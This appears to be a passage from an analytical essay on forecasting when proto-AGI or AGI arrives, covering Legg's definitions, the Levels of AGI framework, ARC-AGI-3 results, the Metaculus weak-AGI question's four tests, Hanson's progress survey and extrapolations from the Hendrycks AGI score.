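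The forecast was therefore between two and a half and a little over five years too early. Legg's 2011 proto-AGI has already arrived. As of December 2026, it arrived about four and a half years ago if Gato counts, or nearly two years ago if Gemini Robotics was the first system to qualify.

### Levels of AGI

Legg helped write a more careful description, *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), usually called "Levels of AGI". "Levels of AGI" measures a system separately on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, which is how wide a range of tasks it does that well. The general column covers non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

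| Level | Performance on most tasks in its range | Narrow example | General example, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the top 10% of skilled adults | Grammar checkers | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the top 1% of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
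| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero | None |

Morris and colleagues place AlphaZero at the top of their performance scale but classify it as narrow. For levels above Emerging, they compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, so they would compare its English with that of fluent speakers.

Emerging AGI is the level closest to a proto-AGI, because it describes a system that is broad but performs below an ordinary skilled adult on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models had reached this level. Those models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but were only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. By this description, proto-AGI had arrived by 2023 at the latest.

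The Emerging threshold is low. An unskilled person cannot translate from Tamil at all, so nearly any translation is "somewhat better". Unlike Legg's 2011 description, the Emerging level does not require control of movement, so a chatbot with no body can qualify. Morris and colleagues also hold that a definition should concern what a system can do and not how it does it, which would remove Legg's condition that the abilities be learnt.

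Competent AGI is a much higher bar, and Morris and colleagues think it fits most earlier ideas of AGI best, including Legg's. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg also co-wrote, uses "AGI" to mean Competent AGI. It describes current models as "already superhuman in many respects (but not yet general enough)", which puts them below that level. The paper doesn't list the tasks on which they fall short, and Morris and colleagues had conceded that nobody could place systems unambiguously without a standard set of tests. The definition of Competent AGI also doesn't specify what percentage of cognitive tasks counts as "most". Someone who thinks it means 60% could put the best models of late 2026 at Competent, but someone who thinks it means 95% probably would not.

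### Minimal AGI

In December 2025 Legg gave a 50% chance that "minimal AGI" would arrive by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he defines it as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI would follow three to six years later and cover the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies.

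He also made his earlier test more demanding by giving the teams who look for weak points months to search and access to every detail of the system. The system would fail if they found a single ordinary thing that people can do and it can't. This is stricter than Competent AGI, where a system may be bad at a minority of tasks.

Legg estimates that minimal AGI is still in the future. He also said in December 2025 that it could arrive in roughly two years, which means around the end of 2027. His median estimate is "by 2028", which is one to two years from December 2026, depending on whether it means the start or the end of 2028.

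In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the day were already AGIs. As Morris and colleagues summarise the argument, generality is what matters, and these models had it because they could discuss a wide range of topics, do many kinds of task, work in several languages, handle more than text and learn a new task from a few examples. A comment in *Nature* in February 2026 also argued that general intelligence already existed. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made similar claims about it.

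Much of this dispute is about which level to call AGI, so two people can agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Morris and colleagues place the definition that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig used at the Emerging level and Legg's at Competent. They place OpenAI's official definition, systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, at Exceptional.

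They replied to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that generality must come with performance, so a model that writes code or does mathematics but isn't reliably correct is not yet good enough. Later results have weakened that example more than the principle. Genewein and colleagues list AI results from 2026, including a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Few people could do either. The remaining objections concern things that people find easy.

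### Unfamiliar games

The best-measured of these was that AI plays badly in games it has never seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, launched the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test this. It has 135 small turn-based games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. The games use no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and things that pursue goals. An easy opening level lets the player discover the controls, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

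The score depends on how few actions the player needs. For each level it is roughly

(h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the number that a typical successful person took on a first attempt. An AI that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels weigh more, and only a player who finishes every level can get full marks for a game. A small bonus for beating the human number can make up for slow levels elsewhere. Thinking time is free, so the benchmark measures how much experience a player needs and says little about speed or reflexes.

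A typical person would clearly score less than the 100% usually reported for people. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them completed it. The number h comes from those who completed the level, so the people who gave up don't affect it. In a hypothetical five-level game, if six of the ten finish at the pace of h and the other four stop after level two, the finishers get 100%, the others get 20%, and the group averages 68%.

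At launch, the best AI model scored 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic still scored below 1%. Scores then rose very fast.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup with the maker's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 0.5% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
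| Gemini 4 Argon, by December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, by December 2026 | 81.2% | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, by December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September scores, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December scores. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) ("GPT-6.2 Astra gets 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but users point out flaws") also reports the perfect score, the first by any model.

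In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write as it plays. The other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning. No leading model had previously got past the first level of that game.

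ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage in the standard setup, which also treats all companies' models alike. But the setup with memory seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players could remember their earlier thoughts. A person who kept only the thoughts they wrote down would play worse too. With memory, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than h on 96% of levels.

Training on similar games may explain part of the rise. ARC Prize believes this happened with its older puzzles, because a Gemini model used their colour code correctly without being told it. To limit this, ARC Prize made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately unlike the public ones, but a company could still invent thousands of its own to train on. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* and said the key question was how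 robust the ability is. He expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite endings.

Still, the spring 2026 version of the objection is no longer convincing, because the best score rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in just over five months. A forecaster who took the low scores in March as a sign that minimal AGI was many years away would have had to revise that view by September. The foundation plans to release a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test the invention of new ideas. That ability is closer to Legg's full AGI than to minimal AGI, because most people rarely invent anything.

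### Uneven ability and learning on the job

Uneven ability is now a better objection. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, so a high average on benchmarks doesn't guarantee acceptable work. But Epoch employs skilled researchers, and most people would presumably fail its standard too. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that AI can replace such workers than against the claim that these models are minimal AGI.

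Differences between benchmarks are even weaker evidence. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. People are also better at some things than others, and a model would fail Legg's test only if it couldn't do something that people typically can.

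*ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason to expect such gaps. It argues that models reason well only where they already know enough about the subject and training can check answers automatically, as in programming, while people can reason about subjects they know little about. If this is right, models should do worst at ordinary tasks with no clear right answer, as Marcus also expects. When the foundation wrote this, models scored below 1% on its games. Their later, higher scores count against the stronger version of the claim, because the games required very little prior knowledge.

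Learning after deployment is the other gap. In 2023 Legg said that language models had memory in their context window and in their weights. The context window is the text a model can currently use, and it resembles a person's working memory. The weights change slowly through training. People also have episodic memory, which lets them hear a name once and recall it the next day. Legg thought models lacked this and would need a design change to gain it.

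Developers have so far made a lot of progress by having agents keep notes. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built an agent for the ARC-AGI-3 contest on a freely available language model. The agent tests guesses about a game with a few actions at a time. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files, which it can reread when its context window fills up. It scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard without updating its weights on the test games, using a single graphics card for nine hours. Frieder designed the agent for this contest, so its score is weaker evidence of general ability than Astra's, but the method would work for other tasks.

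Files like these would let a model recall a name the next day. It is less clear that they could replace the way a person gets better at a job over months, partly by absorbing things that are hard to write down. A game that most people finish or abandon within ten minutes is too short to test that kind of learning, but the teams in Legg's proposed test would have months to test it.

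## The Metaculus question that turns weak generality into four tests

A forecast is much easier to check when its target is a list of tests with pass marks, which neither Legg's 2011 description nor "Levels of AGI" provided. Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast future events, has had such a list since 18 January 2020, when *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) opened for forecasts. About 1,800 people have answered, and their combined median was 3 September 2027 in the latest available snapshot, from the second half of 2026. By this description, the forecast distance is about nine months from December 2026.

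### How 1,800 forecasts become one date

On a question like this, each forecaster enters a probability distribution over possible dates. Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast and numbers these forecasts from 1 (the oldest) to N (the newest). It then averages the distributions, giving forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n. The date shown on the question's page is the median of that average.

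These weights strongly favour recent forecasts. With 1,800 current forecasts, the newest 85 carry about 65% of the weight, so a few dozen people who update after a big news story can move the date by months. Someone who forecast in 2021 and never updated has almost no influence. Averaging can also put the median on a date that few forecasters favour. If about half the weight is on next year and the rest is on the late 2030s, the median falls in between.

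### The four tests

The question resolves when one AI system can do all of the following:

1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of understanding pronouns.
3. Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of an SAT, the American college admission exam, from about 2015 to 2020. The system sees only images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
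4. Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The question describes all four tests as easy for a typical college-educated person. This slightly overstates how easy they are, since three-quarters of students who take the SAT score below the pass mark for the third test.

Each test seems to stand for a broader ability. The Turing test covers conversation with someone who is looking for mistakes, and the pronoun test covers common sense. The exam covers reading a page and reasoning about it, and the limit on past exams is meant to stop a system from passing by memory. The game covers learning to act in an unfamiliar place where rewards are rare. Together the tests come fairly close to Legg's 2011 list, except that they require controlling a game instead of a body and don't test hearing.

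The system must also be "unified". According to the passage Matuschak quotes from the question, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, or report its progress and name objects while playing. This rules out a chatbot joined to a separate Atari program. The requirement is less clear for today's agents, which can write and run their own programs. If a language model trains a small network to play the game and then uses that network to play, forecasters could disagree about whether that is one system or two.

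### The Turing test

In a Turing test, a judge chats by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest of this kind. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forum essay from 2023, describes the final as it stood in 2018. Each of four judges held four rounds of questioning, with 25 minutes per round to question one program and one person. A program that fooled half the judges would have won the silver medal. The contest ended after 2019, and a separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as "ambiguous".

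The best evidence on current systems comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who ran their main experiments at the University of California San Diego and published them in a scientific journal in 2026. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. One study had 126 undergraduates and another had 158 people from an online survey platform. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI side by side for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Judges who could not tell them apart would pick the AI half the time.

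Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. With only the information that they were in a Turing test, they dropped to 36% and 38%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, got 23%. Jones and Bergen then repeated the test with 205 new participants and 15 minutes of conversation, and judges chose GPT-5 59% of the time.

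How would that do in a Loebner final? Suppose each of four judges independently picks the program with probability p. The chance that it fools at least two of them is

1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³.

For p = 0.59 this is 81%. For p = 0.5, where judges cannot tell the program from a person, it is only 69%, so even a perfect imitation would miss the medal nearly a third of the time. A single four-judge final is far too small to establish that a program passes "reliably", as the question requires.

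The bigger difference is in the judges. According to the forum essay, a judge trying to expose a program can find its weak point and keep pressing there. The essay's author could usually spot a bot in an online game within two minutes. Most of Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk, whereas an expert might ask for something that commercial models refuse to do. In an earlier trial with GPT-4-Turbo, a much older model, the judges had no time limit and all but one identified the machine.

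Metaculus forecasters expect AI to pass an ordinary Turing test sooner than an adversarial one. They gave a 60% chance in *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* For *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (Metaculus, 2022), their median in October 2025 was May 2029. The original question asks for a silver-type test. Current models can probably pass one if the judges are ordinary people, but nobody has shown that they can pass with expert judges.

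Passing may also mean less than it seemed to in 2020. Judges tended to trust a partner who made typing mistakes or didn't know things, so a model that can answer every question correctly has to hide this to pass. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

### Pronouns and school mathematics

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't determine which object is meant, so the reader has to know something about trophies and suitcases. WinoGrande, the question's example of a robust version, leaves out items that a program could solve from word associations alone.

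Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four tests as met in February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT. The credit to GPT-3 is too generous, because although it came close to 90% on the original Winograd sentences in 2020, OpenAI reported only about 78% on WinoGrande. GPT-4 got 87.5% in 2023, still just short of the threshold. Models have improved so much at language since then that it would be very surprising if current models failed, though developers now have little reason to report results on such an old test.

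The mathematics test is even less in doubt. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the SAT math section in 2023, above the pass mark of about 600. Several models proved research-level theorems in 2026, and models that can do that can also do school mathematics from a picture.

The limit of ten exams is hard to meet and to verify, because language models learn from huge collections of web text, which very likely include far more than ten SAT papers, and companies rarely publish what is in them. A new exam written after a model's training ended would serve the rule's purpose, because the model could not have memorised it. But using one would not satisfy the rule itself, which limits what is in the training data, and the exam would not date from 2015 to 2020 either. Forecasters who relied on the exact wording would have good reason to complain if Metaculus accepted it.

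### Montezuma's Revenge

In this 1984 game, an explorer collects keys and treasure in an underground pyramid full of skulls and deadly drops. DeepMind's Atari learner of 2015 did badly at it, mainly because points are rare. Reaching the first key takes about 70 decisions, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026), and a program that learns from reward has nothing to learn from until then. One remedy is to reward the program for finding new things, but *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that most such methods fail to score at all in this game.

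The Atari draws 60 frames a second, so 100 hours of play is 21.6 million frames. Specialised programs can explore the whole level, but usually not within 100 hours. *TopoExplore* (2026) compares a new exploring program with an older one, Go-Explore. Both typically reach a fifth room within a million frames, or less than five hours of play. Both find all 24 rooms in about 60% of runs, and those runs take a median of 42 or 43 million frames, or nearly 200 hours. In its best-known form, Go-Explore also returns to promising places by loading a saved state of the game, which the game's controls don't allow.

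Lintunen and Machado's program, Wayfarer, learns from a single continuous stream of play, as a person would. It discovers multi-step skills on its own, such as moving right and climbing down a ladder, and chooses among them. After 0.4% of its training, or under four hours of play, it had seen only the first room, yet its skills already worked in rooms it had not seen. This is a small part of the transfer that Legg wanted. But the full training took 200 million frames, or more than 900 hours of play, and people still did at least as well at the game. The fourth test is also harder than winning, because a player can finish the level after visiting 15 of the 24 rooms.

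None of these programs can hold a conversation, so none could satisfy the unity rule. General models can talk, but nobody seems to have published a run in which one explored all 24 rooms. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a language model with a game learner, but tests it only in the first room, where people had defined the important locations in advance.

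Indirect evidence is more encouraging. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes a dungeon game in which the player must remember rooms, keys and hazards from one attempt to the next. Anthropic's Opus 5, working in the company's coding tool, matched the best human player's top score in every trial. It needed 2.3 attempts on average, while that player needed five. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used about half as many actions per level as people did on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. These results suggest that finding the way around the pyramid is within reach, but they are much weaker evidence about timing a jump over a moving skull.

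In 2023, Matuschak thought that a specially trained GPT-4 could pass the first three tests but was too slow to play Montezuma's Revenge in real time. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes a trial of Operator, OpenAI's first agent for using a computer, on a simplified imitation of the game. Operator worked out a grappling tool without help, then got stuck on a ladder because it could not see that it was moving up. It finished after its user told it to keep pressing the button. *Pushing Operator* concludes that AI had met the question's original intention, but the trial is weak evidence for this because the game had been adapted to the agent's poor vision.

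The wording may help a slow model because the limit is the "equivalent" of 100 hours of play, which arguably allows the game to pause while the model computes its next move. At one decision for every four frames, a common setting, 100 hours allows 5.4 million decisions. At an assumed but plausible one cent each, they would cost $54,000. A model that wrote small programs for running and jumping would make far fewer decisions. Its training data would probably also include walkthroughs that describe the map, and the question has no rule against that.

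### Why nobody has resolved it

As of December 2026, current models very probably have the ability that the second and third tests measure, and they can pass an ordinary version of the first. Their ability to pass the fourth is unproven. Mollick's three passes came from three different models, but the question requires one model to pass all four tests.

Nobody has much reason to put one model through all four tests. An AI company gains little from testing its model on Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game, and it would have to remove exam papers from its training data to meet the question's rules. Researchers who work on the game want better learning methods and have no use for a Turing test. The contest that might have supplied judges for that test no longer exists.

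On a separate betting market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because of two of these obstacles, the game and the unity rule. Announcements from AI companies don't affect this question, because only the four tests count. That includes Brockman's statement about GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, which Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

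### A date that kept moving away

The forecast's early history comes from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the rest comes from snapshots of the Metaculus site. The last column shows the range of dates containing the middle half of the combined forecast's probability.

| When | Shown by | Median | Years away | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | The Decoder | About 2050 | About 30 | |
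| About spring 2022 | The Decoder | October 2042 | About 20 | |
| About spring 2023 | The Decoder | January 2026 | Nearly 3 | |
| December 2024 | Metaculus | December 2026 | 2.0 | September 2025 to October 2029 |
| July 2025 | Metaculus | May 2027 | 1.8 | December 2025 to May 2030 |
| September 2025 | Metaculus | April 2027 | 1.6 | January 2026 to May 2030 |
| October 2025 | Metaculus | October 2027 | 2.0 | |
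| March 2026 | Metaculus | April 2028 | 2.1 | |
| June 2026 | Metaculus | June 2028 | 2.0 | November 2026 to March 2032 |
| Between July and October 2026 | Metaculus | September 2027 | 0.9 to 1.1 | September 2026 to November 2029 |

The distance fell from about 30 years to under three between 2020 and 2023. In March 2026, Mollick remarked that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 (Blockchain.News), so much of the drop probably came before that release. The distance then stopped falling. From December 2024 to June 2026, the median date moved about 18 months later, roughly as much time as had passed. Only the latest snapshot departs from this pattern.

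### Slow progress or awkward wording?

Between October 2025 and June 2026, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI moved eight months later, while the median for a harder question moved four months earlier, from June 2033 to February 2033. The harder question is about the first "general AI system" and adds robotics, expert knowledge and a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges. By the latest snapshot, its median had moved earlier again, to November 2030. This is evidence against explaining the constant distance by slower AI progress than forecasters expected, because people who thought progress was stalling would have moved both dates later.

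Different but probably overlapping groups of forecasters answered the two questions, and four months is a small shift for a date in the 2030s. Still, the shift is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown.

The other explanation is that forecasters were predicting when somebody would satisfy the question's wording, which would keep the distance constant. If an event occurs at a constant rate λ per year, the median wait is always ln 2 / λ, however long people have already waited. A median of two years gives λ ≈ 0.35, or about a 29% chance in any given year. An event that depends on somebody deciding to run an odd set of tests might well behave like this, whereas the wait for a steadily improving skill should get shorter.

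A constant chance doesn't fit the forecast perfectly. With a two-year median, it would put the middle half of the forecast between 0.8 and 4 years away, but in June 2026 the middle half ran from 0.4 to 5.7 years. So forecasters probably disagreed about the chance itself, with some expecting a resolution within months and others doubting that anyone would ever bother to run the tests. The probability they gave to dates after the year 2200 supports this. It rose from 1.0% in December 2024 to 1.5% in July 2025 and 2.2% that September, while AI was visibly improving. Almost nobody expects AI to fail at school mathematics and an Atari game for another two centuries, but a question can easily stay open forever because of its wording.

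Slow progress does explain part of the delay. Forecasters on an older question, *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (Anthony, 2017), expected this by about June 2019. Specialised programs could explore much of the level by then, but they needed far more play than a person does, and the best ones still usually need more than 100 hours. Some of the delay also reflects earlier forecasts that were too optimistic. In mid-2023 the crowd gave a 25% chance that the question would resolve by July 2024. The essay on the Loebner Prize argued that a resolution by then was hard to imagine, and the question did not resolve by that date.

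The question's wording seems to explain most of the rest. But forecasters also take some account of capabilities, since after June 2026 the median moved earlier by more than nine months, though the four tests did not change. Better models make it more likely that one will pass the tests as a by-product of something else.

The Metaculus date is therefore best treated as a forecast of two waits added together, one for AI to gain the ability and one for somebody to demonstrate it under the rules. The first wait may already be close to zero, and a public trial of the game would do much to show whether it is. Even in real time, 100 hours of play would take just over four days. If a current model explored all 24 rooms in that trial, the main remaining obstacle would be the limit on old exam papers, which no improvement in ability can remove.

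## Estimating what share of the distance has been covered

Another way to reach a date is to estimate how much of the distance AI has already covered. If it covered a share f of the way in T years, the whole distance takes T/f years at the same pace, so the time left is

T/f − T = T(1 − f)/f.

A field that has come a quarter of the way in ten years therefore has thirty years to go. When f is small, halving it roughly doubles the wait, so estimating 5% instead of 10% can change a forecast from two centuries to four. The formula also works only if the endpoint is fixed and the pace is steady. Forecasters have mostly applied it to human-level ability, which is further off than a proto-AGI.

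### Hanson's survey

Robin Hanson, an economist, worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993 and presented a paper at a 2012 conference on probability in AI. The demonstration that impressed him most there was a program that wrote sentences about simple videos, although human judges thought only 26.7% of its sentences were true. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that the parts of AI he knew best had come 5% to 10% of the way to human level in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference who had been in the field that long roughly agreed. At that rate, 10% leaves 180 years to go and 5% leaves 380.

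Until 2017, Hanson kept asking people, mostly those he met at talks and workshops, how far their own subfield had moved towards human ability in the previous twenty years and whether progress had sped up. He asked them to judge the subfield as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because a definition made up afterwards would favour whatever had worked.

The answers varied widely. Thore Husfeldt gave less than 0.5% for explanations that people can understand, and Aaron Dollar gave less than 1% for robotic grasping. Melanie Mitchell estimated 5% for reasoning by analogy, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, and Claire Cardie 20% for language processing. According to Boi Faltings, constraint satisfaction (finding values that obey a set of rules, as in timetabling) had passed human level before the twenty years began.

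Hanson surveyed only about 15 people and did not choose them at random. Timothy Meese, who answered 5%, studies human vision, so his answer may not concern AI. In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI), AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI will arrive, converted the answers into waiting times, with a median of 372 years from 2020.

Of the nine people who answered the question about acceleration, four thought their subfield was speeding up, three thought it was steady and two thought it was slowing down. When AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) first listed the answers, only Dollar had reported a speed-up. The other three, David Kelley, Henry Kautz and Jeff Legault, added their answers in 2015 and 2016 and dated the speed-up to the previous two to five years.

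### When the pace changes

Suppose that the pace starts to double every d years. In t years AI then covers as much ground as it would have covered at the old pace in

(d / ln 2)(2^(t/d) − 1)

years. If R years remain at the old pace, the new wait is

t = d log₂(1 + R ln 2 / d).

For R = 180 and d = 5, the bracketed term is about 26 and its logarithm is 4.7, so the wait falls from 180 years to a little over 23.

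| Share covered in 20 years | Years left at a steady pace | Years left if the pace doubles every 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 41 |
| 5% | 380 | 29 |
| 10% | 180 | 23 |
| 20% | 80 | 18 |

The estimates that assume steady progress differ by a factor of almost 25, but those that assume accelerating progress differ by a factor of little more than two. If the pace keeps doubling, the doubling time matters more than the share of the distance covered. With a doubling time of ten years instead of five, the 180-year estimate falls only to about 38 years.

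Hanson first posted his estimate shortly before many-layered neural networks took over speech recognition, computer vision and then language. Cardie's 2013 estimate of 20% implied that language processing would take another 80 years. Less than twelve years later, OpenAI had released GPT-5, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave it full marks for reading and writing on a scale based on well-educated adults. If full marks count as human level, the field covered the last 80% almost seven times as fast as Cardie's estimate implied. The paper's tasks cover everyday literacy, so someone who counts all human use of language would put the date for reaching human level later.

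The assumption of a steady pace failed. Cardie could have misjudged the share instead, but that alone would explain the result only if language software had already been more than 60% of the way to human level in 2013, which is hard to believe.

AI Impacts also asked machine-learning researchers about progress in a larger survey in 2016. From 107 usable answers it calculated a median wait of 36 years from 2020, a tenth of the figure from Hanson's survey. The result varied greatly with experience in the subfield: answers from people with less than ten years implied a wait of 24 years, while those from the eight people with at least twenty years implied 142. AI Impacts suggests that newcomers may overestimate the significance of recent progress. Alternatively, progress may have sped up, as 67% of the respondents believed, so that newcomers' answers covered only the fast years. Later events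 favour the second explanation, and a forecaster who suspects acceleration should probably measure f over a short recent period.

### Ten abilities from psychology

Hanson's experts had to guess f. *A Definition of AGI* instead provides a score, on which 100% means matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote the paper with 32 others, including Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the score.

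That theory, named Cattell–Horn–Carroll after three psychologists, underlies nearly all major IQ tests, as Fourati (2025) points out in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. It puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. McGrew's version has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and arrived at ten for machines, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026).

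The framework gives each of the ten abilities 10 points and divides them among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for finding hidden rules, 2 for inferring what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. A standard test of adaptation is a card game in which the player must work out the sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

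| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Points missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer a question about history | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | Compare two short tunes | 2 | 4 | 6 |
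| Long-term memory storage | Recall a name learnt yesterday | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | React to a signal at once | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 | 43 |

GPT-5 scored zero on only one broad ability, long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because the model has to relearn its context in every interaction. GPT-5 also scored zero on the narrower skills of avoiding made-up facts, visual reasoning and adaptation. GPT-4 got zero for vision and hearing because the version they scored could not process images or audio.

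Newer models would presumably score higher, but the project's website still listed only these two in August 2026. In September, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra's published results with the many tests researchers have proposed for AGI, and found that nobody had yet evaluated Astra directly on some of the proposed components. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4, working as an agent with tools, to beat GPT-5's score, especially on memory, but highly doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability.

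### A straight line to 2029

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the score rose by 30 points in 29 months. GPT-4 had been 73 points short of the target, which makes f equal to 30/73, or 41%. The time left after GPT-5 is then

29 × (43/73) / (30/73) = 29 × 43/30 ≈ 42 months,

which ends in early 2029. By this description of AGI, the distance from December 2026 is a little over two years. The same line passes through 74% in December 2026, so anyone willing to score one of today's best models could test it.

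Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, reached a similar date by instead considering what each missing ability would require. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), he gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The straight line reaches 95% around September 2028.

The agreement is mildly reassuring, but a straight line fits any two scores, so these two are no evidence that the pace is steady. Ten of the 30 points came from adding vision and hearing, a step that can't be repeated.

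A bigger problem is that 23 of the 43 missing points are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where GPT-5 scored no better than GPT-4. If each ability continued at its own pace, reasoning would reach full marks about a year after GPT-5's release, and working memory, which rose by two points and needs six more, would take until late 2032. The three abilities that did not improve would never reach full marks, so the 2029 date depends on them starting to improve.

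### A lower bar for a proto-AGI

A proto-AGI needs far less than 100%. *A Definition of AGI* explains that a perfect score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested areas, which is more than a college degree implies. If an average of 50% is enough for a proto-AGI, GPT-5 passed that threshold in August 2025, about 16 months ago, and the straight-line projection to 100% overstates the wait by at least three and a half years. If 25% is enough, GPT-4 had already passed in March 2023.

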